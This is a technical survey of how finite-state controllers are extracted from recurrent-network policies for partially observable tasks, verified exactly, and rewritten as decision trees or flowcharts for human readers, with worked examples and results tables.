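### Why the controller has an exact value

Suppose the environment is in state s and the controller is in node n. The state determines the observation, the node and the observation determine the probabilities of the actions and the next node, and the model gives the probabilities of the next state. The pair (s, n) therefore contains everything needed to predict the next pair. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, state this as a theorem: the pairs form a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. The chain is finite, and the value of each pair satisfies a linear equation:

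V(s, n) = R(s, n) + Σ P(s′, n′ | s, n) × V(s′, n′)

R is the expected immediate reward, and the sum covers all possible next pairs. Solving these equations gives the controller's value without any simulation.

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a robot on a grid of 12 cells sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays put. A controller with four nodes moves the robot right three times, then up and down between safe cells forever. There are at most 12 × 4 = 48 pairs of cell and node. The robot reaches the safe column on schedule with probability 0.9³, or 0.729. The equations also cover events with no fixed time limit. For example, the expected number of attempts t needed for one successful move satisfies t = 1 + 0.1t, so t is about 1.11.

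A policy that depends on the whole history produces an infinite chain, because every step creates a new history. A recurrent network's memory vector can also keep taking new values. Finite precision does limit how many values a computer can store, and *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) notes that a memory of B bits has at most 2ᴮ states, but this limit is too large to help in practice. Lexpop's recurrent layer has 32 units, and storing just one 32-bit number for each takes 1,024 bits, which allows about 10³⁰⁸ states.

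Hudák and colleagues therefore estimate the network's value by running it, usually for more than 2,000 episodes. With that many episodes, an estimated probability of 0.61 has a standard error of about 0.01. Runs that haven't reached the target by the limit of about 600 steps count as failures, so the true probability of reaching it could be slightly higher.

Checking a controller is far easier than finding a good one. Chakraborty and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some controller stays safe with more than a given probability. A model checker can check this for a given controller in time polynomial in the sizes of the model and the controller.

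### Merging histories that lead to the same behaviour

Lexpop has two extraction methods. Both treat the network as a black box and learn from just over a million recorded steps. The first is Alergia, an algorithm from 1994 that Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, adapted to decision processes. It works as follows:

1. Arrange the recorded histories in a tree, so that histories with the same beginning share a path, and count how often the network took each action at each point.
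2. Compare two nodes of the tree. For every possible next observation, test whether the action frequencies differ by more than chance, then repeat the test for the nodes that follow.
3. If no test finds a difference, merge the two nodes, combine the branches below them and add up the counts.
4. When no more merges are possible, convert the counts into probabilities.

To see a merge, take a made-up robot that observes "clear" or "blocked" and either goes forward or turns. Its network produces these counts:

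| History so far | Times the next observation was "blocked" | Times the robot then turned |
|---|---|---|
| clear, go | 100 | 62 |
| clear, go, clear, go | 50 | 29 |
| blocked, turn | 50 | 20 |

After the first two histories, the robot turns in 62% and 58% of cases. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. If the tests for "clear" and for later steps also show no difference, Alergia merges the two nodes, and the new node has 91 turns in 150 cases. The second history is the first with another "clear, go" added, so the merge creates a loop. The controller now stays in this node for any number of clear steps and no longer counts them.

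Whether the third history stays separate depends on the test. Mao and colleagues treat two frequencies f₁/n₁ and f₂/n₂ as compatible if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) × √(½ ln(2/ε))

With ε = 0.05, the limit here is 0.33. The first and third histories differ by 0.22, so their nodes could merge. Hudák and colleagues instead use a more sensitive χ² test. For this pair, its statistic is 6.5, above the usual 5% limit of 3.84, so the nodes are not merged. For the first two histories, the statistic is only 0.2, so their nodes can merge. This test preserves more of the network's memory but produces slightly larger controllers.

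With enough data, Alergia can recover the right structure. When Mao and colleagues tested it on a simulated slot machine with 437 states, it reduced a tree of 48,373 nodes to exactly 437 states, although it was learning a model of the machine rather than a policy.

The algorithm tends to merge too many nodes when it has little data. In Mao and colleagues' version, two nodes automatically pass a test if one of them has no data for it. One of Lexpop's tasks has about 158,000 possible observations, so a million steps provide fewer than seven per observation on average, even before separating them by history. A controller may therefore be small only because there was too little data to tell histories apart.

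### Fixing the number of nodes in advance

The second method trains another network to imitate the first, but restricts its memory to a fixed number of nodes. Hudák and colleagues call this network a self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network. At each step it scores every node, and the scores determine the probability of moving to each one. The user sets the number of nodes directly, whereas in the quantized bottlenecks that Koul and colleagues used for Atari players, the number of possible codes grows exponentially with the code's length.

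Picking a single node at random blocks gradient descent, as rounding does in those bottlenecks. The Gumbel softmax therefore replaces the pick with a smooth approximation:

y = softmax((p + g) / τ)

Here p contains the scores, g is random noise and τ is a "temperature". The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, so each node has the highest noisy score with exactly its assigned probability. Suppose the noisy scores of three nodes are 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5. At a temperature of 1, y is about (0.60, 0.27, 0.13), a blend of all three nodes. At 0.1, it is (0.9997, 0.0003, 0.0000), which is almost a definite choice of the first. Training starts with a higher temperature and gradually lowers it.

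To extract the controller, the program feeds every combination of node and observation into the trained network and records the resulting probabilities. It then deletes nodes that the controller can never reach. Some combinations may never have occurred in the recordings, so the probabilities for them are extrapolations. The model checker uses these probabilities to compute the controller's value if the combinations can occur in the model.

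### How much value the controllers keep

Hudák and colleagues compare Lexpop with SAYNT, a solver that works directly from the model. SAYNT, described in *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023), combines a method that explores the beliefs the controller could have about the hidden state with one that searches through possible controllers. Each method uses the other's results to improve its own. Both become difficult in large problems. Even in one tiny example, finding the best three-node controller by search alone required considering about 20 billion candidates.

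The table shows the values on seven tasks, and higher is better on all of them. The Lexpop columns average the middle half of ten runs. The Gumbel controllers have three nodes, and the numbers in brackets are the average node counts of the Alergia controllers.

| Task | States | Observations | SAYNT | Network | Alergia | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 22 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
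| rocks-16 | 11,000 | 2,700 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | 2,200 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | 3,700 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 21,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 889 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

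In drone-2-8-1, the network reaches the target with an estimated probability of 0.61. Controllers with three and five nodes both reach it with probability 0.58, and the solver's controller reaches it with probability 0.40. On the large models, SAYNT relied mostly on an initial policy without memory and did not improve on it within its 30-minute limit.

More nodes don't guarantee a better controller. In network-5-10-8, Alergia's 11-node controller loses 1.20 points of the recurrent network's value, while the three-node Gumbel controller loses only 0.15.

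SAYNT clearly beats the Gumbel controller on rocks-16, but most of the gap was present in the network before extraction. The network is 11.26 points behind SAYNT, and the controller extracted from it is 11.79 points behind. Better training would help, while a more faithful controller could recover only about half a point.

On a laptop processor, training took about 23 minutes and extraction took 2 to 8 minutes. Verification took up to six times as long for Alergia's controllers as for the Gumbel ones, which fits the difference in the size of their Markov chains. In maze-10, for example, 20 nodes give up to 96,000 state-node pairs, while three nodes give up to 14,400.

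None of these figures measures how often a controller chooses the same action as the network. Hudák and colleagues measure fidelity by the value the controller keeps. The small losses in value may not come entirely from extraction. The recordings come from a version of the network that cannot choose illegal actions, whereas in the evaluated version the simulator replaces illegal actions with random ones.

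A controller can also pass the check without agreeing with its teacher. In the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, the teacher is a planning program that chooses actions by simulating possible futures, rather than a trained network. In the grid example, the first controller learned has a single node and always moves right. The model checker rejects it because four successful moves take the robot off the grid, which happens with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. After further queries to the planner, the method learns the four-node controller, which meets the required safety level of 0.7. The procedure then stops, even if the planner would act differently from the controller in other situations.

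### When a few nodes are not enough

A controller's exact value is only as reliable as the model used to compute it. Hudák and colleagues therefore also consider families of models that share their observations and actions but differ in their dynamics or rewards. They look for a controller that has a high value even in the model where it does worst. After each extraction, a program finds that model and adds it to the network's training set. Training then continues, and the cycle repeats.

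One family, avoid-large, contains 7,056 models with obstacles that move back and forth in different places. As training went on, the network improved faster than the extracted controllers, widening the gap between them. To find out why, the researchers trained a similar imitating network with a continuous memory, and it performed about as well as the original network. They conclude that the extracted controllers' limited memory caused the gap.

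The control run is good evidence that the recordings contained enough information. It is less conclusive about the number of nodes, because it removed the whole discrete part of the network, including the random choice of nodes and the layers around it. Comparing controllers with 10, 20 and 50 nodes would test the effect of that number directly.

The explanation is plausible, though, because a controller in this family has to infer the obstacles' positions from experience. Identifying one of 7,056 models takes 13 bits, while the ten nodes allowed here can store just over three. A good policy may not need to identify the model exactly, but a network that learns to distinguish more cases will be harder to imitate with ten nodes. The Gumbel controllers still did better than an earlier model-based method, with an average worst-case value of −170.5 compared with −228.4. The earlier method did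 better on the two families with the smallest models.

When an extracted controller fails its check, the remedy may be to add nodes or to train the network further. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) proposes choosing between them based on the controller's action probabilities at the critical states that the model checker identifies. If the probabilities are nearly even, the controller is probably guessing, and the network needs more training. If the controller strongly favors one action but still fails, it gets more nodes. In the paper's example, three states look identical, and a one-node controller that always goes up reaches the target with probability 1/3. Because it always chooses the same action, the method adds a node. The controller can then alternate between up and down, and it reaches the target with the required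 probability of at least 0.9.

### Three nodes and 474,000 table entries

Hudák and colleagues describe their extracted controllers as small, which is accurate if one counts nodes. But the controller needs an entry for every combination of node and observation, so the table can still be enormous:

| Task | Method | Nodes | Maximum table entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | Gumbel | 3 | 66 |
| maze-10 | Alergia | 20 | 440 |
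| drone-2-8-1 | Gumbel | 3 | 2,667 |
| network-5-10-8 | Gumbel | 3 | 11,100 |
| evade-n17 | Gumbel | 3 | 474,000 |

The three-node controller for evade-n17 has about 470,000 entries, roughly a thousand times as many as the 20-node controller for the maze. Each entry contains ten probabilities, seven for actions and three for next nodes, which makes 4.7 million numbers in total. The original network has only about 15,000 weights apart from the layer that reads the observation, so for this task the controller is probably a longer description than the network.

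The controller has only three nodes, so its memory of the past is one of three values, and a reader could try to find out which histories lead to each. Even three may be more than evade-n17 needs. It has only about two states per observation, so the current observation reveals most of the state, and a controller with no memory might do nearly as well. Drone-2-8-1 has almost 600 states per observation, which makes it a better test of memory.

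The random choices also make the controller harder to understand. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that randomized policies are less predictable and therefore harder to test and explain. If an entry gives two actions a probability of 50% each, the reader can't tell whether the network itself acts at random or whether the controller has merged two situations in which the network acts differently.

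The table is easier to shrink when the observations consist of named quantities such as positions. Many entries may then follow the same rule, and a decision tree can replace them with a few tests. Azeem and colleagues use this method to make such controllers more compact.

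## Controllers with memory rewritten exactly as decision trees

A finite-state controller is a finite table, so a program can read every entry and build decision trees that reproduce the whole table, without sampling the controller's behaviour. Synthesis tools computed the controllers below, each from a model of a system and a specification such as "never hit the car in front". None comes from a trained network, although Hudák and colleagues extract similar tables from networks.

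The technique started with controllers that have no memory. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that turns these controllers' lookup tables into decision trees. A lookup table has one row per state and can have millions of rows, which is too many for a person to read and often too many for the small processor that runs the controller.

### Splitting until no error remains

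The program measures how mixed a group of rows is by its entropy, −Σ pᵤ log pᵤ, where pᵤ is the share of rows with action u. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1 if the rows are split evenly between two actions and 0 if they all have the same action. For each possible test, the program splits the rows into two groups and adds up their entropies. It keeps the test with the lowest total, then repeats the process in each group until every group has entropy 0.

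Suppose a table has eight rows, for temperatures of 18, 19, 20 and 21 degrees with a window open or closed, and the heater is on at 18 and 19. Testing whether the window is open leaves two evenly mixed groups, with a total of 2. Testing whether the temperature is at most 19 gives a total of 0, so the tree needs only this test.

Machine-learning programs usually stop splitting earlier, because a tree that fits every training example tends to do worse on new ones. Here the table contains every case, and a single wrong entry could break the safety guarantee. The procedure always finishes, since in the worst case it gives every row its own leaf. Like CART, it is greedy, so it may not find the smallest tree. For one aircraft controller with 2,135,056 rows, the exact tree has 456,929 leaves, or fewer than five rows per leaf on average.

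### Choosing among permitted actions

Many synthesized controllers are permissive, meaning they list several acceptable actions for a state. An exact tree has to reproduce each list. A tree that names just one permitted action per state can be far smaller.

The 2020 paper illustrates this with a building that has ten rooms and two heaters. The permissive table covers 26,244 states, and its exact tree has 8,648 tests. Choosing one action per state before building the tree reduces this to 2,703 tests, and choosing while the tree grows reduces it to three. The smallest tree turns on the first heater if room 2 is at or below 20.625 degrees, and the second heater if room 5 is. It doesn't test the other eight rooms, so the building needs two temperature sensors instead of ten.

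To choose actions during construction, the program counts how many rows in the current group permit each action and provisionally gives each row its most common permitted action. It then picks a test and recounts in each half. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021), in *dtControl 2.0*, improve on this rule. Their reason is clear from a table of six states with coordinates x and y:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 |
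|---|---|---|
| y = 3 | a or c | b or c |
| y = 2 | a or c | b or c |
| y = 1 | a | b |

Action c is the most common, so the older rule assigns it to the upper four states and tests y first. It then needs a second test to separate a from b in the bottom row. The newer rule uses the actions that all states in a group have in common. It tests x first, and one test is enough because every state on the left permits a and every state on the right permits b.

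If the specification only requires the controller to stay safe, any permitted action satisfies it. If the controller must also reach a goal, a state might permit both waiting and moving, and a controller whose tree always chooses waiting would never reach the goal. Ashok and colleagues note that the synthesis tool can prevent this by permitting only actions that make progress.

A tree of this kind also leaves out most of what the table contains. In a cruise-control example, the table has about 300,000 rows and takes up 418 MB. The exact tree has 987 nodes, counting tests and leaves. The tree with one action per state has three, and it only slows the car to its minimum speed. That is safe, but it doesn't show a reader when the car may accelerate.

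### Tests supplied by experts

An 11-node tree with tests derived from the equations of motion can represent the same cruise controller with all of its permitted actions. Whether a car may accelerate depends jointly on its speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them, and tests on single variables can only approximate this relationship.

*dtControl 2.0* lets an expert enter a template such as d + (vₒ − v_f) × c₀ > c₁, where d is the distance and vₒ and v_f are the speeds of the two cars. The program looks for suitable values of c₀ and c₁. An expert can also choose each test by hand, or set the program to accept a complicated test only if it separates the actions at least twice as well as a simple one.

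The values of some variables are names rather than quantities. If red is 0, blue is 1 and green is 2, a test like "colour ≤ 1" depends on an arbitrary numbering, and no single threshold can separate red and green from blue. The program can branch on the names instead.

In both papers, reading a small tree for the cruise controller helped the researchers find a mistake in the model. According to the 2020 paper, the tree's rules made the car brake when the car in front was far away, which made no sense. The tree was accurate, but the model did not describe the system its designers intended.

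### Where trees win and where they lose

The 2021 paper also compares trees with binary decision diagrams, a standard way to compress tables. These diagrams test one binary digit at a time, always in the same order, and store identical parts only once. The table shows six of the 19 controllers from probabilistic models:

| Controller | Table rows | Diagram nodes | Tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pacman.5 | 232 | 330 | 33 |
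| csma.2-4 | 7,472 | 1,059 | 103 |
| echoring | 104,892 | 43,165 | 1,543 |
| rectangle-tireworld.11 | 241 | 498 | 373 |
| elevators.a-11-9 | 14,742 | 6,750 | 9,883 |
| pnueli-zuck.5 | 303,427 | 50,128 | 150,341 |

The tree has the lowest count for 14 of the 19 controllers, the diagram for three and the plain table for two. Trees do badly when a controller uses many different actions, because few states can then share a leaf. If every state had its own action, a tree for n states would need n leaves and n − 1 tests, almost twice as many nodes as the table has rows. The rectangle-tireworld controller comes close to this. With ordinary tests only, its tree has 240 tests and therefore 241 leaves, one for each state, so it is just the table with added tests for finding the right row.

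Trees also have to repeat a group of tests everywhere it is needed, whereas a diagram stores it once. But diagrams are hard to read. A simple condition like "temperature ≤ 19" takes at least five tests on binary digits, and the fixed order of tests prevents each branch from starting with the most useful one.

*Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) combines decision trees and decision diagrams. The method takes the tests from an exact tree, puts them in a fixed order and merges identical parts. For the permissive ten-room controller, the tree has 8,648 tests, the ordinary diagram 1,102 and the combined form 344. Across 25 controllers, the combined form has 16% fewer tests than the tree on average, though in one case it has 46% more. Merging shows a reader that two situations call for the same remaining decisions. But because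 several paths can lead to the same point in a diagram, a point there may not identify a single set of reasons, as it would in a tree.

### Two trees for each memory node

These methods can handle a controller with memory by treating the memory node as another variable. The tree may then contain tests such as "memory node ≤ 2", which are as arbitrary as tests on numbered colours. Azeem and colleagues instead keep the memory nodes and put the trees inside them, calling the result a DT-FSC (decision tree and finite-state controller).

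In their controllers, memory node n and the current observation z determine the action, a = γ(n, z). The next observation, z′, then arrives, and the controller moves to the node n′ = δ(n, z, z′). The translation goes through the memory nodes one at a time:

1. List the action for every observation in the table.
2. List the next memory node for every pair of current and next observations.
3. Use dtControl to build one exact tree from each list.

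The transition list is usually much longer than the action list. With 100 observations, a memory node can have up to 100 action entries and 10,000 transition entries.

The translation doesn't change the number of memory nodes, the usual measure of a synthesized controller's complexity. Randour (2025) argues in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* that this measure is partly a side effect of describing controllers as state machines and can differ from what people would call simple. The number also depends on the convention used to draw the machine. Each state in the Moore machines extracted from Atari players has one action, so a policy with five actions needs at least five states. In Azeem and colleagues' form, one memory node can hold an entire memoryless policy.

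### A mouse in a maze

The paper's main example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. A corridor of five cells runs along the top, and passages lead down from its two ends and its middle. The cheese is at the bottom of the middle passage, and traps are at the bottom of the other two. The mouse starts in one of the three passages but doesn't know which. It perceives only which directions it can move in, so cells with the same openings look identical. The paper gives each kind of cell a colour.

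The controller has two memory nodes and starts in node 0. Apart from a first step that places the mouse in the maze, its tables come down to this:

| Observation | Open directions | Node 0 | Node 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (passage) | Up, down | Go up | Go down |
| Cyan (right corner) | Left, down | Go left | Does not occur |
| Yellow (corridor) | Left, right | Go left | Go right |
| Green (left corner) | Right, down | Switch to node 1 | Go right |
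| White (middle junction) | Left, right, down | Switch to node 1 | Go down |

A few tests on the open directions can replace the colours. In node 0, the action tree tests only whether left is open. The mouse goes left if it is and up otherwise. The transition tree needs two tests, because the controller switches to node 1 exactly when the next cell is open both to the right and downwards. In node 1, the mouse goes down if it can, except in the left corner, where right is open and left is closed. If it can't go down, it goes right. The controller never leaves node 1, so that node's transition tree is a single leaf.

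None of these trees tests whether the mouse can go up, so that part of the observation is irrelevant. The transition tree in node 0 also does not use the current observation, although the table allows transitions to depend on it.

Under the whole policy, the mouse goes up and then left until it has seen the left corner or the middle junction. After that, it goes right until it reaches the junction, and then down to the cheese.

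The memory node therefore records whether the mouse has already been at the left corner or the junction. In a blue cell, a mouse that has been to neither could be in any of the three passages and has to go up to find out which, while a mouse that has been to one of them must be in the middle passage, directly above the cheese. In a yellow cell, the node indicates which end of the corridor the mouse came from. One could replace the node with this yes-or-no feature and write the policy as a single tree, but the label "node 1" doesn't describe the feature, so a person has to work it out from the conditions for entering the node.

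Azeem and colleagues acknowledge that, for a maze this small, a picture with arrows may be easier to understand than the trees. But the picture grows with the maze, while the trees can stay the same size as long as the rule doesn't grow.

### How much smaller the controllers become

The researchers translated two sets of controllers. Those in the first set reach a target with certainty, while those in the second aim for a high probability of success or a high total reward. The ratios below are table rows divided by tree nodes, as geometric means:

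| Set | Controllers | Transitions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Second | 29 | 5.54 | 1.66 |

A row gives the value of every observed variable (two values of each for a transition) plus the result, while a tree node contains only one test or one result. Using trees therefore shortens the text by more than these ratios.

The averages also hide large differences. Three controllers in the second set have only one memory node, so each one's transition tree is a single leaf that keeps the controller in that node. One of these leaves replaces 4,912 rows. Without these three controllers, the average for transitions falls from 5.54 to about 3.8. In a pursuit task from the first set, 296,100 transition rows become 14,003 tree nodes, which is still far too many to read.

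Some action trees have more nodes than their tables have rows. In a rock-collecting task, 627 rows become 740 nodes. A tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, so it has fewer nodes than the table has rows only if the average leaf covers about two rows or more.

Translating the first set of controllers took 352 seconds in total, while synthesizing them took 5,643 seconds, 4,715 of which went into a single controller. Without that controller, translation took about 329 seconds and synthesis about 928. Translation took longer than synthesis for five of the 11 controllers, but it never took more than 83 seconds, so time is hardly an obstacle.

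### Going back one node at a time

Controllers in the first set have a structure that allows smaller trees. The synthesis tool builds these controllers backwards from the target. Node 0 is a memoryless policy that reaches the target from some observations. Node 1 is a policy that reaches either the target or a situation that node 0 can handle, and later nodes follow the same pattern. When the controller runs, it starts in a late node and jumps to an earlier one as soon as it receives an observation that the earlier one can handle.

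With ten nodes, node 9 may have to jump to any of nine earlier nodes, node 8 to any of eight, and so on. In the worst case, the transition trees have to distinguish 45 destinations in total (9 + 8 + … + 1).

Azeem and colleagues replace the long jumps with a "skip" action, which moves the controller back by one node without doing anything in the environment. The controller keeps skipping until it reaches a node with a real action for the current observation. Each of the nine later nodes now has only two possible destinations, itself and the node before it, so there are 18 in total. (The count of 45 leaves out the option of staying in the same node. With that option included, the comparison is 54 to 18.)

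Skipping raises the average reduction from 13.5 to 16.37 for transitions and from 1.7 to 1.87 for actions, but in one interception task it increases the size of the transition trees from 11,421 to 14,157 nodes. It can also make a decision slower to follow by hand, because a reader may have to go through several skips to find the action that a direct jump would have given at once.

### A rover that goes in circles

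To test whether the trees are understandable, the researchers tried to explain several controllers themselves. One controls a rover that must cross a six-by-six grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right without running out of fuel or entering a dangerous cell near the target. The rover observes its approximate fuel level, the directions in which it can move and whether it is at a refuelling station. A full tank holds eight units of fuel, and each move uses one. The ground is slippery, so a move sometimes carries the rover two cells instead of one.

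The original controller has five memory nodes, 50 action rows and 555 transition rows. The trees have 39 and 45 nodes. In the first memory node, the rover refuels whenever it can. Otherwise, its route depends in effect on two tests:

| Can go north? | Can go west? | Position | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Starting corner | South |
| Yes | No | Left edge | East |
| Yes | Yes | Away from both edges | North |
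| No | Yes | Top edge | West |

These rules are easy to read as sentences, but it is less obvious that a rover following them moves south, east, north and west and ends up where it started. Azeem and colleagues report that they had to work out for themselves that the rover "goes in circles", and that they could not see this in the original tables, which had 605 rows and no visible structure.

The rules also don't include the reason circling is useful. A second refuelling station is in the third column of the third row. From the starting corner, the rover lands there only if it slips on both the move south and the move east. Otherwise it returns to the corner, refuels and tries again. Each failed lap uses at most five units of fuel, so the rover can keep trying safely. Once the rover has refuelled at the second station, the controller switches to another memory node, which sends the rover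 south to the bottom edge and then east to the target. The purpose of the laps depends on how the rover slips, which is part of the environment's model, so even an exact description of the controller alone could not include that purpose.

In a related task, a robot can observe only whether it has hit an obstacle or reached the exit. Each action tree is a single leaf, and the controller uses its memory nodes to count steps: one south, three west, three south, then east until the exit. A reader has to work out the policy almost entirely from the order of the nodes.

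These case studies are encouraging, but the readers were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well. They tested whether the representation led to sudden understanding, and they describe this test as subjective.

### What exactness buys and what it costs

An exact translation has the same value as the original controller and keeps every safety guarantee. The main doubt about trees that only imitate a network, such as those extracted for Pong, is that a fault in the tree may not exist in the network. But if an exact tree takes a strange action in a situation that can occur, the controller takes the same action.

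Because the trees match the controller exactly, they also reproduce its arbitrary choices. One of the controllers that Azeem and colleagues translated treats simulated patients with suspected heart disease. Its first memory node is fairly sensible, starting with an electrocardiogram and allowing an invasive procedure only after a positive stress test. Later nodes choose between treatments at random, because the synthesis tool had stopped exploring those situations. Azeem and colleagues treat the probabilities of these random choices as hints about which treatment is preferable, but they find the policies hard to interpret and recommend combining them with human expertise.

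Random choices can also prevent compression. An exact tree needs separate leaves for probabilities of 0.61 and 0.62. The controllers here contain a limited number of random choices, but controllers extracted from networks can have slightly different probabilities in every entry. One would probably have to round those probabilities first, and the translation would then no longer be exact.

An exact tree can also be large because many policies are often equally good, and a synthesis tool returns only one of them, which may happen to be complicated. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example with about a million states. The exact tree for the tool's policy has about 393,000 tests. An equally good policy needs none, because it always takes the same action where that action is available and a random one elsewhere.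 A large exact tree therefore shows that the table is complicated, but the problem may still have a simple solution.

Giving up a little performance can make trees much smaller. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot on a hillside that has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles. Whichever way the robot tries to move, it has a 10% chance of sliding south.

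| Tree | Nodes | Loss in probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 33 | 0 |
| Without decisions that don't affect success | 21 | 0 |
| Near-optimal | 5 | At most 0.001 |

The 21-node tree leaves out, among other things, cells that the robot never reaches. Someone who wants to understand the robot's behaviour doesn't need those cells. The five-node tree sends the robot up to the top edge, right to the far edge and then down. This route is easy to remember, but on the way up the robot risks sliding into an obstacle. The original controller avoids this risk by moving right. A safety inspector may want to see that precaution, but the five-node tree omits it.

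Andriushchenko and colleagues show a similar trade-off in a slippery maze. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree with at least four tests on its longest path. A tree with at most two tests per decision takes 13.3 steps. In one cell, a robot following this smaller tree walks into a wall and stays there until it happens to slip upwards. The smaller tree is only half a step slower on average, but it doesn't show what the best policy does in that cell.

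Their method can also start from an exact tree and replace one part at a time. For a network protocol with 1.5 million states, it reduced the tree from 236 tests to 22 in half an hour and lost less than 1% of the performance. For another protocol, it reduced the tree only from 841 tests to 452 in an hour. Building an exact tree is much faster, and dtControl took less than two seconds for each controller in their main comparison.

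The methods for near-optimal trees limit the loss in performance but not the number of changed actions. Even if the exact tree is too large to read, one can still use it to list every situation in which the small tree acts differently.

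## Flowcharts of learned planning strategies tested on people

Azeem and colleagues read and judged their own trees, and Kohler and colleagues ranked policies by measures that don't require human readers. Only experiments can show whether a redescription helps people who had no part in making it. They might use it to carry out the policy by hand, to predict what the policy will do next, or to notice where it goes wrong. Someone who can do one of these can't necessarily do the others; for example, a person might follow a policy exactly without noticing its mistakes.

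### Deciding what to look at first

*Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) presents AI-Interpret, a method that turns a learned planning strategy into a flowchart. The researchers tested the flowcharts on people doing the same kind of planning.

In the task, a person sees a map with six routes of three stops each. Each stop has a hidden payoff, which can be negative. Clicking on a stop reveals its payoff and deducts one point. The person can take a route at any time and earn the sum of the payoffs along it. Without clicking, the person can only guess which route is best, but revealing every stop wastes points.

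AI-Interpret redescribes a policy that chooses each click based on what earlier clicks revealed. If a map has 12 stops, and each is either unrevealed or shows one of four values, the policy has to cover 5¹², or about 244 million, situations. The researchers compute the best clicking strategy from a model of the task by either reinforcement learning or dynamic programming, so the policy is not always a trained network.

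### From recorded clicks to a flowchart

The features are predicates, statements about a possible click that are true or false given what the person has seen so far. Examples are "this stop is already revealed", "this is the deepest stop among those still hidden" and "the last click revealed the highest possible payoff". Because the predicates describe the possible click as well as the situation, one short rule can cover every stop on the map, whereas a tree that named a particular stop in each leaf would need at least one leaf per stop.

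AI-Interpret builds the flowchart as follows:

1. Run the policy and record its clicks. These recordings are the demonstrations.
2. Evaluate the predicates for every click the policy made and for those it could have made but didn't.
3. Search for a short logical formula that is true for the first group of clicks and false for the second. The formula lists several combinations of predicates, and a click is allowed if it satisfies at least one combination in full.
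4. If no short formula both fits the demonstrations and earns a high return, group similar demonstrations into clusters, set some clusters aside and search again.
5. Draw the formula as a flowchart and replace each predicate with a phrase from a dictionary that the researchers wrote by hand.

To use the flowchart, a person picks a hidden stop and answers the questions about it. The answers lead to either "click" or "don't click". If the result is "don't click" for every stop, the person chooses a route.

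Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, give a formula for maps on which the payoffs vary most at the final stops. It means clicking the deepest hidden stops until all the final stops are revealed or the last click showed the highest possible payoff. The first stopping condition is needed because "deepest" is relative to what is still hidden. Without it, a person who had revealed all the final stops would go on to click the middle stops, which would then be the deepest ones still hidden.

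The same group later applied the approach to people's own clicks. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021) reports that the method was about as reliable as manual analysis for the most common strategies and took about six days instead of 120.

### What the dropped demonstrations contained

Skirzyński and colleagues kept about 59% of the demonstrations. A formula that fits those well may fit the rest badly. If the demonstrations are equally long, a formula that agrees with the policy on 95% of the clicks in the kept demonstrations and 50% of those in the others would have an overall fidelity of about 77%.

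The losses are also systematic, since the clusters that no simple formula covers are likely to contain the policy's exceptions, such as a change of plan after a surprising payoff. The flowchart still gives an answer in those situations, so a reader can't tell where it departs from the policy. To understand how the policy plans, a reader would also need the dropped demonstrations, perhaps with a separate formula for each large cluster.

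### Following the instructions

Skirzyński and colleagues ran four experiments. Three compared people who had a flowchart with people who had none, each on a different class of planning task, and the other compared the flowcharts with training by performance feedback. They conclude that the flowcharts improved people's planning and worked better than feedback. However, scores did not improve significantly on maps where the payoffs vary less and less along the route. Becker and colleagues add that the flowcharts helped less when the best strategy was more complex.

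The flowchart groups were paid for following the flowchart and the control groups for their scores, so part of the difference in how closely people followed the strategy may come from the incentives. The incentives don't explain the flowchart groups' gains in score as easily, since only the control groups were paid for scoring well.

Becker and colleagues then tested whether the flowchart was the best format. They gave 21 people a flowchart of the most demanding strategy from the earlier experiments, and another 21 the same strategy as a short list of steps. They compared both groups with 60 unaided people from one of those experiments. Click agreement is the share of clicks that fit the strategy, with a penalty for stopping too early.

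| Aid | People | Click agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 31% | 4.2 |
| Flowchart | 21 | 68.8% | 5.5 |
| List of steps | 21 | 85.2% | 6.6 |

A randomly chosen person with the flowchart had a 93% chance of following the strategy more closely than a randomly chosen person without an aid. Scores were about 0.5 standard deviations higher with the flowchart and 0.9 higher with the list. The flowchart's gain has a p-value of 0.027, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

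People with the list also finished each round faster, in 21 seconds instead of 32, probably because the list gives the next click, whereas flowchart users have to think of a click before they can check it. List users also have to remember which step comes next, much as a finite-state controller keeps track of its current node. The difference in score between the two formats was not statistically significant.

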